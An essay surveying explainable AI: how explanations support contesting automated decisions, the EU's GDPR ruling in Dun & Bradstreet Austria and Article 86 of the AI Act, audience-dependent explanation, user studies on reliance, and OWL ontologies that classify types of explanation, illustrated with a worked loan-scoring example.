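Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to help people contest decisions, and complain that very little research on explainable AI addresses this. They argue that people care about justification because they want to challenge decisions that are obviously wrong or that they find unacceptable. They add that explaining something in conversation is close to arguing about it. People offer causes and then defend them as real and relevant, as Antaki and Leudar found and as the philosopher Douglas Walton holds in his theory of explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that people who receive an explanation should be able to reply to it and discuss whether the decision was justifiable.

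In the loan case, the lender might begin by citing the applicant's debts of 12 thousand. The applicant could answer that 3 thousand of this belongs to a former partner. If that is right, the score is 30 − 2 × 9 = 12 and the lender should approve the loan. The applicant could instead ask why debts count double, and the lender would have to produce evidence about repayment.

Both sides need records, so Mittelstadt and colleagues want researchers to work out what a system must store for people to find wrong inputs and misclassified cases later.

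### Explainers with an interest in the outcome

The lender chooses which explanation to give, and it would usually prefer that the applicant accept the refusal. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a malicious explainer can pick a convenient counterfactual, and can also prevent a challenge by giving a seemingly rational basis for an unjustifiable decision. For example, an explainer could attribute the decision to a postcode or to "leadership" when that feature is a proxy for a legally protected one.

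An explainer can mislead without lying. Suppose a lender uses our formula but deducts another 5 points for anyone living in a district where most people belong to one ethnic minority. An applicant from this district has an income of 30, debts of 9 and no guarantor, so the score is 30 − 18 − 5 = 7 and the lender refuses. It then writes, "With debts of 7.5 thousand, you would have got the loan." This is true, since 30 − 15 − 5 = 10, and anyone who tests it on the model can confirm it. But the applicant would also have got the loan with an address elsewhere, scoring 12, and nothing in the letter would prompt them to ask about that.

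Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that dialogue could reduce the danger. Dialogue helps an applicant who thinks to ask about the address, if the lender answers honestly. If the applicant suspects nothing or the lender lies, someone other than the lender has to examine the model.

### Whether contesting a decision requires an explanation

People can contest some decisions without first learning how they were made. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of US product liability law, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design. In some US discrimination cases, such as those about jobs and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself.

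The information an applicant needs depends on the complaint. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says, for example, that a right to correct errors requires seeing the errors, and a right against discrimination requires seeing which factors the decision-maker used. Our applicant needs only a copy of the data on file to find the missing guarantor. Refusal rates by district would reveal the 5-point penalty better than any number of letters about debts. Repayment rates on either side of the threshold would show whether it is in the right place.

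Error rates are much less useful to an individual. In the trial, the neural network would have refused 1,000 of the borrowers, 600 of whom repaid their loans. A lender could reasonably refuse all 1,000, since losing money on 40% of its loans would ruin it, but the error rate would not help any of the 600 prove that they would have repaid. Most lenders also don't know this rate, because they never find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

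A right of appeal to a loan officer who assesses the application afresh avoids part of the problem, because the officer doesn't need to know how the model reached its output. But the applicant still has to decide what evidence to send, which is hard without knowing which of the model's many inputs mattered.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that society generally expects an explanation only when a decision affects someone else, it would be useful to know about an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. For example, a lender might not have checked an applicant's credit report, or might have treated two apparently identical applicants differently. They note that explanations take time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. However, a refused applicant usually can't tell what the lender checked or whom it approved. If applicants had to find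 reasons for suspicion first, many with good complaints would never make them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting a decision-maker's incentive to act badly as a reason for suspicion.

Some challenges therefore don't need an explanation, but a person who doesn't yet know what went wrong will often need one to choose which challenge to make.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

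European law similarly links explaining a decision to contesting it. When a significant decision about a person is made solely by automated processing, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided that it did.

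The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer called CK in the judgment. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

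An expert whom the Vienna court appointed thought that the agency should give CK:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

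The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could give her point of view and contest the decision. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. A company can't avoid the duty by pleading that its system is complicated. Someone who deduced a decision from a network's millions of weights might therefore satisfy Hempel's account of explanation but not the GDPR. Our lender's rule is so short that stating it might be enough.

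The Court suggested that telling a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. It left the assessment to the Vienna court and did not hold that a counterfactual is always enough. The letter from the lender with the district penalty might not be enough, because the Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. In the letter, the lender correctly explains how lower debts would have changed the result but conceals its use of the address.

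The Court dealt with the accuracy of the input data separately. People can check their data under the general right to see what a company holds about them, which is in another part of the same GDPR article. CK had been refused despite her apparently good standing, and the Court held that if the actual assessment differed from the result she had received, the agency had to explain the difference.

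Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for people whose explanation comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, because a court that has the real calculation can check whether the explanation matches it. But a company that doesn't claim secrecy doesn't have to submit anything under this procedure, so checking its explanation would depend on the authority using its general power to demand information.

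The duty does not require the agency to justify its scoring method. The Court of Justice did not require it to show that its scores predict who pays their bills. An agency that accurately explained a worthless method would have met this duty, and CK would have to challenge the method when she contested the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out another right to an explanation, under the EU's AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation of the system's role in the procedure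 and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the final decision, such as when a loan officer weighs a model's score against other evidence. The explanation would then have to cover both the refusal and how the officer used the score.

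Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. An applicant could argue that a system only has to be listed in Annex III, and a lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

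When a high-risk system is already on the market as the classification rules start to apply, the amended Act covers its operators only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in early 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

BEUC wants official guidelines that interpret Article 86 in line with the Court's judgment. It also wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, because "a right to complain without actionable information is not effective". The aim is sensible, but the wording of Article 86 may not support it. A lender could describe the system's role and the main elements of a refusal without mentioning the data, even if biased data gave reason to doubt that the refusal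 was justified.

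## Whether a good explanation depends on who is asking

European law requires explanations that the recipient can understand, so a formula that satisfies an engineer may not be enough for a customer. Many researchers argue more broadly that an explanation is only ever good for a particular person with a particular purpose. Some versions of this claim are much easier to defend than others.

### Four people and one refusal

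Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a system is opaque only relative to somebody. It is opaque to a person who does not know all its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the things that person could cite to explain its outputs. He then matches people to questions by their roles, using the example of a bank that assesses the risk of loans with a trained system:

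- A teller who enters the data asks *what* the system does with it, and needs to know, for example, that a date of birth starts with the year.
- The employee who makes the decision, the applicant and outside examiners mostly ask *why*. The employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.
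- Engineers ask *how* the system gets from input to output, because they have to change it.

The questions come from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science. Answering a "why" question, in Zednik's sense, means relating the system's variables to features of the world, so it may require looking outside the system rather than inside it.

The refusal of our applicant, who has an income of 30, debts of 12 and no guarantor on file, calls for similarly varied answers:

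| Who asks | What they have to decide | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal or apply again | There is no guarantor on file, and with debts of 12 thousand you would need an income of 34 thousand |
| Loan officer | Whether to overrule the model | The score is 6 and the threshold is 10, with figures on how often past borrowers who scored about 6 repaid |
| Auditor | Whether the lender treats applicants lawfully | The full rule, the inputs it uses and the refusal rates in each district |
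| Developer | What to repair | How the records of old loans led the model to count debts double, and how the software treats an empty guarantor box |

However, a person's role is only a rough guide to the explanation they need. Zednik thinks that applicants need answers to "why" and can leave "what" to the tellers. But if a clerk forgot to enter the guarantor, the applicant most needs to see what went into the system. In a similar example from Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anne believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Buchholz also points out that an applicant interested in machine learning may want to know how the system works as well as why it refused her.

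### What users want to know

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer and arrived at nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the system's performance, and the others are "how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The last is about how much an input could change without changing the result. For an approved applicant with an income of 40, debts of 5 and no guarantor, the income could fall as low as 20.

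They then interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM and extracted 170 questions that users asked or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of these. Of the other 46, they set aside 22 as too specific to one product and sorted the rest into five more kinds, including questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

Designers often ranked questions about particular decisions at the top and repeatedly put questions about performance at the bottom, partly because lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret. One designer, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but they may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Another designer had tried LIME on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME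 attributed a poor forecast for a pair of jeans to their boot cut, and she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

The study shows that methods and users' questions don't match neatly, but it is weaker evidence of what users need. All the designers worked for one company, and they reported their users' questions second-hand. They also named many factors besides a person's role that affect what users need, such as how urgent the decision is and whether the user is new to the system. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into a design process that starts from users' questions and maps them to techniques. Paterakis and colleagues have since compiled a bank of 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

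### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

Buchholz offers a rule for choosing a method. One specifies the *topic* (what to explain), the *stakeholder* (to whom) and the *goal* (why they want it), and then adopts an *instrument*, such as LIME or a counterfactual, if and only if it furthers that end. Specifying the end more precisely rules out more instruments. Counterfactuals, for example, seem to suit an applicant who wants to contest a decision, but not one who wants to know how to get a different result next time, because counterfactuals ignore how the things the applicant would have to change affect one another.

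This is sensible, but it leaves the hard part to others, since only experiments can establish whether a counterfactual helps people contest decisions. Buchholz also uses "explanation" for whatever an explanation method produces, whether or not it meets any philosophical definition. His account is therefore about choosing tools, and is compatible with either Hempel's or Woodward's theory of explanation.

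Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define an explainer as able to explain a system to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes that matter in the conversation. The emphasis on inference matters because a person may know many facts about computers and still be unable to work out why one has broken down.

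One of their examples shows that the inferences may also depend on how well people can relate a rule to what they already know. A model predicts congestion at a road junction using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels from traffic cameras makes congestion more likely. The rule is equally simple whichever pixels it uses. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can relate the rule to anything they know about traffic. If they show a car park in another part of town, people know what the pixels depict but not why it matters. If they show the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, an engineer can predict whether the rule will keep working during roadworks.

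The purposes in Nyrup and Robinson's definition are those of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, who may not be the audience. Those people can therefore ask what an applicant *should* be able to do. For example, a regulator can say that a refusal letter fails to explain the decision for the purpose of contesting it, even if most applicants don't intend to contest it and the lender would prefer that they didn't.

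More recent versions of the view emphasise conversation. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, treat explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a 72-year-old woman, Margaret, whose health app flags a pattern in her symptoms. When she asks why, it lists her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. The answer is accurate and might have suited her doctor, but it confuses Margaret, and she doesn't mention it to the doctor.

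### Different selections or different truths

The idea that explanations depend on the audience may mean two things. The *selection thesis* is that different people need different selections from the facts. The *relativity thesis* is that what is true, or what explains what, varies with the audience.

The loan table supports only the selection thesis. The auditor may have no use for the applicant's letter, but it is still true that an income of 34 would have brought approval. The developer may care only about the training records, but that doesn't change what the score depended on. An applicant's conviction that the lender objected to blue ink doesn't make the ink relevant. People often need different answers because they are asking different questions, and each question can have an answer that is correct for everybody.

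Zednik seems to hold the selection thesis. He says that many explanations of a system are equally legitimate but not equally useful to a given person. Páez wants explanations to suit their users' context and interests, and he does not require them to be strictly true. But he rejects van Fraassen's theory of explanation because he thinks it lacks any objectivity.

Nyrup and Robinson go further in their answer to the astrology objection that Kitcher and Salmon raised against van Fraassen. In their version, an AI system forecasts that a patient in a coma will not recover, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, want to know why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that, by their definition, the position of the stars may be a good explanation if the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. But they reply that accuracy is nearly always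 also a purpose, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would usually be paternalistic. They prefer to have that ethical argument openly instead of settling it by definition.

Their reply reduces the problem, but we can make the same ethical argument without calling the horoscope an explanation. We could require an explanation to be accurate enough for its use, choose among the accurate ones by purpose, and call the horoscope a comfort. The loan table would stay the same. A lender would also find it harder to defend a false letter by saying that its purpose was to soothe. The US standards agency, NIST, has principles for explainable AI, which *The Right to Explanation in AI* summarises. They separate the requirement that the recipient understands the explanation from the requirement that it accurately describes how the system reached its conclusion.

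Even if only the selection thesis is true, people who are given different selections may not notice when those selections conflict. *Explanation for Whom?* observes that a developer and a regulator can read the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. It proposes a single record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions and shows where the answers diverge. With such a record, an auditor could see that a letter about an applicant's debts had left out a penalty for the applicant's district.

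### Whether interpretability is the right remedy

If people want explanations for the sake of other goals, something else may serve those goals better. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature provides it. She adds that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which may not require interpreting the algorithm. Researchers who treat a lack of interpretability as the problem, when interpretability is only one possible solution, overlook the others.

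A case from practice gives some support for this. Nyrup and Robinson describe a project in which Sendak and colleagues built and deployed a tool to detect sepsis. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless.

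Buchholz accepts Krishnan's point about goals, and his account incorporates it by allowing that an explanation can be one step towards a further end. Nyrup and Robinson answer the complaint about vagueness with a definition that becomes precise once someone names the audience and the purpose. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position close to Krishnan's on medical models. He argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens particular purposes, namely making sure that a model works on new patients and that clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He compares explanation methods with two alternatives, relying on evidence that a model is reliable and designing interpretable models from the start.

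Krishnan is right about many cases. Refusal rates, for example, would reveal the district penalty better than letters to applicants would. But the rates would only show that something is wrong, and the developer would still have to find out which part of the model to change.

The dispute is still open in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

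### What the usual measures can show

If a good explanation is one that helps its audience, researchers have to test it on people. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 articles on user studies and describes a common scheme that distinguishes how satisfied people are with an explanation, what mental model they form, and how well they perform. The three usual measures roughly match these categories.

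Researchers can test an explanation by asking participants to predict the model's output on new cases. This shows whether people have learned how the model behaves, provided that another group attempts the same cases without the explanation. The result also depends on which cases the researchers choose. Someone told that they need an income of 34 will predict correctly for applicants with debts of 12 and no guarantor, but not for those with debts of 14. People can also predict a model well without knowing how it works inside or whether its decisions are right.

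To measure *task performance*, researchers ask participants to make decisions with the model's help and count how many are correct. This is closest to what a lender or hospital cares about, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 loan applications, and loan officers accept 70% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. They make 63 correct decisions by accepting right outputs and 3 by rejecting wrong ones, a total of 66. If an explanation leads them to accept 80% of each, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74, although they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure *reliance* by counting separately how often people accept the model's wrong outputs and reject its right ones.

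*Rated satisfaction.* Participants rate how clear, useful or trustworthy they found the explanation. Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. But ratings don't show that anyone has learned anything. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant tells a man that it chose a destination because he had mentioned his child and his love of the outdoors. He is satisfied, but nobody can tell from the answer whether those remarks influenced the recommendation.

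### Feeling informed and being informed

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found less of it for facts, procedures and the plots of films. A user who calls an explanation of an AI's behaviour clear, without having had to use it, may be overconfident in the same way.

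People also respond to statements that merely have the form of an explanation. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for jumping the queue. When the request was for 20 copies, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed with the real one. People seem to look at a reason more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more. The experiment measured compliance rather than understanding, but Eiband and colleagues found something similar for software in 2019, when empty explanations of a nutrition app's recommendations produced about as much trust as real ones.

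A model that people can read may also fail to help them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its formula. Those who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than the others. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

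Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly compared ways of evaluating AI explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Results from a task in which people predicted the AI's output did not carry over to a task in which they made decisions with its help. People's ratings of trust and preference also did not predict how well they made those decisions.

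Recent experiments have found the same gap with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

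Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show the same pattern. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people decided no better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

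These are averages over very different tasks, and explanations do help in some, as they did when people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) suggests when to expect this. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. A loan officer can check "there is no guarantor on file" by looking at the application form, but has no similarly quick way to check that income contributed −0.5 to a refusal.

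## Ontologies that classify explanations and their parts

Because different people need different explanations, developers have to decide which kinds a system should offer and find out what data each kind requires. To help, several research groups have built *ontologies* of explanation, which define the parts and types of explanations in a form that software can process.

### Classes, properties and restrictions

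In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Mattioli and colleagues raise an ontological question in this sense when they ask whether an explanation exists independently of us. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable definition of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. For example, a lender's ontology can include credit scores without anyone having to decide whether they exist outside the lender's computers.

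Many ontologies use OWL (Web Ontology Language), a standard language. In OWL, *classes* are kinds of thing, *individuals* are members of classes, and *object properties* are relations between individuals. *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (2026) presents an ontology of AI ethics with classes for principles, requirements and fundamental rights, and properties that connect them. In the loan case, "application" and "person" could be classes, our applicant's form would be an individual, and "has guarantor" would be a property linking an application to a person.

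A *restriction* describes a class by the links its members must have. For example, we could define a guaranteed application as

Application and (hasGuarantor some Person)

which means any application with at least one "has guarantor" link to a person. A program called a *reasoner* can apply this definition in both directions. It puts every application with such a link into the class, and if someone has put an application there by hand, it infers that the application has a guarantor, even though it can't tell who that is.

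A reasoner can also find contradictions. *OCCAM* (2026) points out that most structured data formats don't allow this because they have no formal semantics. If the ontology states that no application can be both approved and refused, and a clerk records one as both, the reasoner reports an error. But it only compares statements with one another, so it reports no error if the clerk forgets to enter a guarantor, because the record is incomplete but still consistent. OWL also treats a missing link as unknown rather than false, so a designer who wants to give "no guarantor on file" as a reason for a refusal has to state it explicitly.

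### An explanation in four parts

Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta wanted software to find explanations for patterns in data on any subject, so they needed a definition of explanation that didn't depend on the subject. In *An Ontology Design Pattern to Define Explanations* (2015), they surveyed philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, computer science, sociology and linguistics. They took this list from Howard Gardner's 1985 map of cognitive science, but replaced artificial intelligence and anthropology with the broader fields of computer science and sociology.

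From the survey they drew an *ontology design pattern*, a small ontology for others to build on. It represents an explanation as (A, P, C, T):

- A is the antecedent event, which does the explaining.
- P is the posterior event, which is what we want to explain.
- C is the context in which both events happen.
- T is the theory that connects them, such as a law of nature or a rule of thumb.

For philosophy, Tiddi and colleagues give a general form with two phenomena, a condition and a law, which is close to Hempel's account. For the other disciplines they give examples:

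| Discipline | Event explained (P) | Antecedent (A) | Context (C) | Theory (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Someone slips on a banana | They weren't paying attention | They were angry or tired | Feelings change how people act |
| Neuroscience | People can do arithmetic | Certain neurons respond to quantities | Numerical calculation | Brain imaging links areas of the parietal lobe to quantities |
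| Computer science | A caveman roasts a lizard painlessly | He uses a long, rigid, sharp stick | Roasting a lizard over a fire | The stick holds the lizard and keeps his hand away from the fire |
| Sociology | Italians live with their parents until later ages | There are fewer and fewer jobs | They can't afford to live alone | Rules of social and economic behaviour |
| Linguistics | "The my book" is not allowed | "The" and "my" are both determiners | English | Only one determiner is accepted |

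In the loan case, A is the submission of an application listing an income of 30 and debts of 12, P is the refusal, C is the lack of a guarantor on file, and T is the lender's rule.

The six disciplines fit one pattern partly because its slots are broad. The theory slot holds a law in philosophy but an experiment in neuroscience, because Tiddi and colleagues found that explanations there don't require laws.

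Bad explanations also fit the pattern. If A is the applicant signing in blue ink and T is the generalisation about ink that met Hempel's requirements, all four slots are filled. Tiddi and colleagues included the context to separate explanations from coincidences, but their only rule about it is that if an explanation has a context, both events share it. A reasoner would therefore infer that the ink and the refusal share a context, without testing whether they are connected.

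The formal restrictions require A, P and C but not T, the theory. Yet Tiddi and colleagues consider an explanation without a theory incomplete, and they criticised their own search program, Dedalo, for this reason. The ontology also has no slot for the alternative in a contrastive question, such as why the lender refused the application rather than sending it for review.

### Nine types and what they require

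Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) reused parts of this pattern in *Explanation Ontology* for a more practical purpose, to let system designers look up which types of explanation would answer their users' questions and what a system needs in order to provide them.

Their ontology connects each explanation to three overlapping groups of attributes:

- *User attributes* include the person's question, situation and existing knowledge.
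- *System attributes* include the system's recommendation (here, the refusal), the task and method that produced it, the knowledge it used and the record of the case.
- *Interface attributes* are what the person would see or choose on a screen, such as the explanation itself and whether it comes as text or a chart.

The nine types come from a literature review published separately in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020). The table gives shortened versions of the questions, with invented answers for the loan case.

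| Type | Question | What the system needs | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Where else has this recommendation applied? | A similar earlier case with an explanation | We refused someone with an income of 31 and debts of 12 for the same reason |
| Contextual | What broader information prompted this? | Relevant information beyond the explicit inputs | We raised our threshold this year |
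| Contrastive | Why this output instead of that one? | Two recommendations to compare, and the facts behind each | We didn't send your application for review because you have been a customer for three years, not five |
| Counterfactual | What if an input were different? | Other inputs and the resulting recommendation | With an income of 34, you would have got the loan |
| Everyday | Why does this make sense? | An account that fits the user's general knowledge | People with large debts have less money left for repayments |
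| Scientific | What studies support this? | Results of scientific research | A study found that people with large debts default more often |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if we followed this? | A working imitation of the situation | In a simulation, refusing such applications reduced our losses |
| Statistical | What percentage of similar cases turned out this way? | Numerical evidence about the outcome | Of past borrowers who scored about 6, 30% defaulted |
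| Trace-based | What steps led to this? | A record of the system's steps | 30 − 2 × 12 = 6, which is below 10, and there is no guarantor on file |

The third column summarises what Chari and colleagues call *sufficiency conditions*, which they wrote as questions for designers and as OWL restrictions for software. For example, an explanation is contextual if it is based on a recommendation and on contextual knowledge about either a situation or the record of the case. An explanation is scientific if it draws on knowledge from a study or a scientific method, either directly or through a recommendation that used such knowledge.

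An explanation can meet these conditions and earn its label without being good. The two versions also don't always match. For contextual explanations, the question is whether the extra information would give better insights, but the OWL restriction only requires a link to contextual knowledge, so a lender could meet it with context that helps nobody.

### Why Drug B over Drug A?

Chari and colleagues illustrate the ontology with a system that advises doctors on treating diabetes. It proceeds as follows:

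1. A doctor asks, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" This calls for a contrastive explanation.
2. The system, which is planning a treatment, runs a deductive task with two inputs. One is contextual knowledge from the patient's record, that the patient has hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar). The other is scientific knowledge, that Drug B is the preferred drug in the guidelines.
3. The task produces two recommendations. From the record, it concludes that Drug A is not sufficient for this patient. From the guidelines, it concludes that the doctor should use Drug B.
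4. The guideline evidence becomes the *fact* in the explanation, and the hyperglycaemia becomes the *foil*.
5. The explanation links to the question and to both recommendations. Its text is "Guidelines recommend Drug B for this patient".

The text leaves out half of the answer. A doctor who usually prescribes Drug A needs to know that it is not sufficient for this patient, and may also want to know why. The stored data include the fact that Drug A is insufficient, so a better template could include that fact too, but the data leave out the reason, much as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out teeth.

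The word "foil" is also used inconsistently. In Miller's terms, the foil is the alternative outcome, which here is prescribing Drug A, and Chari and colleagues used it that way in their literature review. In their ontology, they redefine it as the facts that would have led to the alternative. Yet their example treats hyperglycaemia as the foil, although their own discussion says it ruled Drug A out. In the loan case, the foil under these three meanings would be the approval, an income of 34, or the score of 6. A designer who mixed them up could write a letter that cites the score of 6 as a way to get the loan.

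The ontology file in *Explanation Ontology* (Das, Gruen and colleagues, 2022) contains a related slip. Its question reads "Why Drug A over Drug B?", but the stored answer still recommends Drug B. A reasoner wouldn't detect the mismatch, because it does not interpret the wording of labels.

### Fifteen types and automatic classification

In 2023 Chari's group published an expanded version, also under the title *Explanation Ontology*. It adds six types from a survey by Zhou and colleagues:

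- *data* explanations describe the data behind a decision or a model;
- *rationale* explanations give the reasons for a decision in accessible language;
- *safety and performance* explanations cover the steps taken to make a system reliable;
- *impact* explanations cover the consequences for the person and for society;
- *fairness* explanations cover the steps taken to avoid bias;
- *responsibility* explanations name the people who run the system and whom to ask for a human review.

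For data, rationale and responsibility, Das and colleagues cite draft guidance from the UK's ICO and the Alan Turing Institute.

The expanded version also covers explanation methods and their outputs, so a designer can record, for instance, that a contrastive explanation draws on a feature attribution. The ontology has 1,707 classes including imports, of which Chari's group introduced 135.

Designers enter an explanation and its links by hand, using an ontology editor, and a reasoner then works out which types it belongs to. Chari's group tried this on five use cases with open data:

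| Use case | Example question | Types the reasoner inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Food recommendation | Why should I eat spiced cauliflower soup? | Contextual and contrastive |
| Employee retention | What is the predicted outcome for this employee? | Rationale |
| Health survey | Who are the most representative patients? | Case-based and contextual |
| Medical spending | What are the patterns for high-cost patients? | Data |
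| Credit approval | What factors contribute most to approval? | Data, case-based and contrastive |

In the food case, the system recommends the soup because cauliflower is in season. The designer records the season as a characteristic of the food and links the explanation to it. The ontology's definition of "environmental context" covers seasons, so the reasoner classifies the season as context and then the explanation as contextual, without the designer having to choose that label.

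The credit case uses anonymised applications from homeowners and has three kinds of user. Data scientists get rules for approval, loan officers get typical customers, and applicants get a contrastive explanation. For the applicants, a separate method finds a minimal set of factors sufficient for good credit, and other factors that would reverse the decision if they changed. The designer enters the first set as facts and the second as foils, and the reasoner then classifies the explanation as contrastive. This classification adds little here, because anyone who has labelled the facts and foils already knows the explanation is contrastive.

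An explanation can be classified correctly and still be misleading. For example, the lender with the hidden district penalty could enter debt figures as the fact and the foil and omit the address. The reasoner would still correctly classify the explanation as contrastive.

Some of the new definitions are also very broad. An explanation counts as a data explanation if it is based on the output of any method that takes a dataset as input. The rules for credit approval therefore fall into this class, although an applicant would take them to be about how the lender decides. The published conditions for a fairness explanation require a dataset and a statement of consequence. A lender could meet a literal reading of them by storing its data together with "You may apply again in six months". The ontology file has a class for statements of bias, so a stricter definition is possible.

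### Evidence from clinicians and designers

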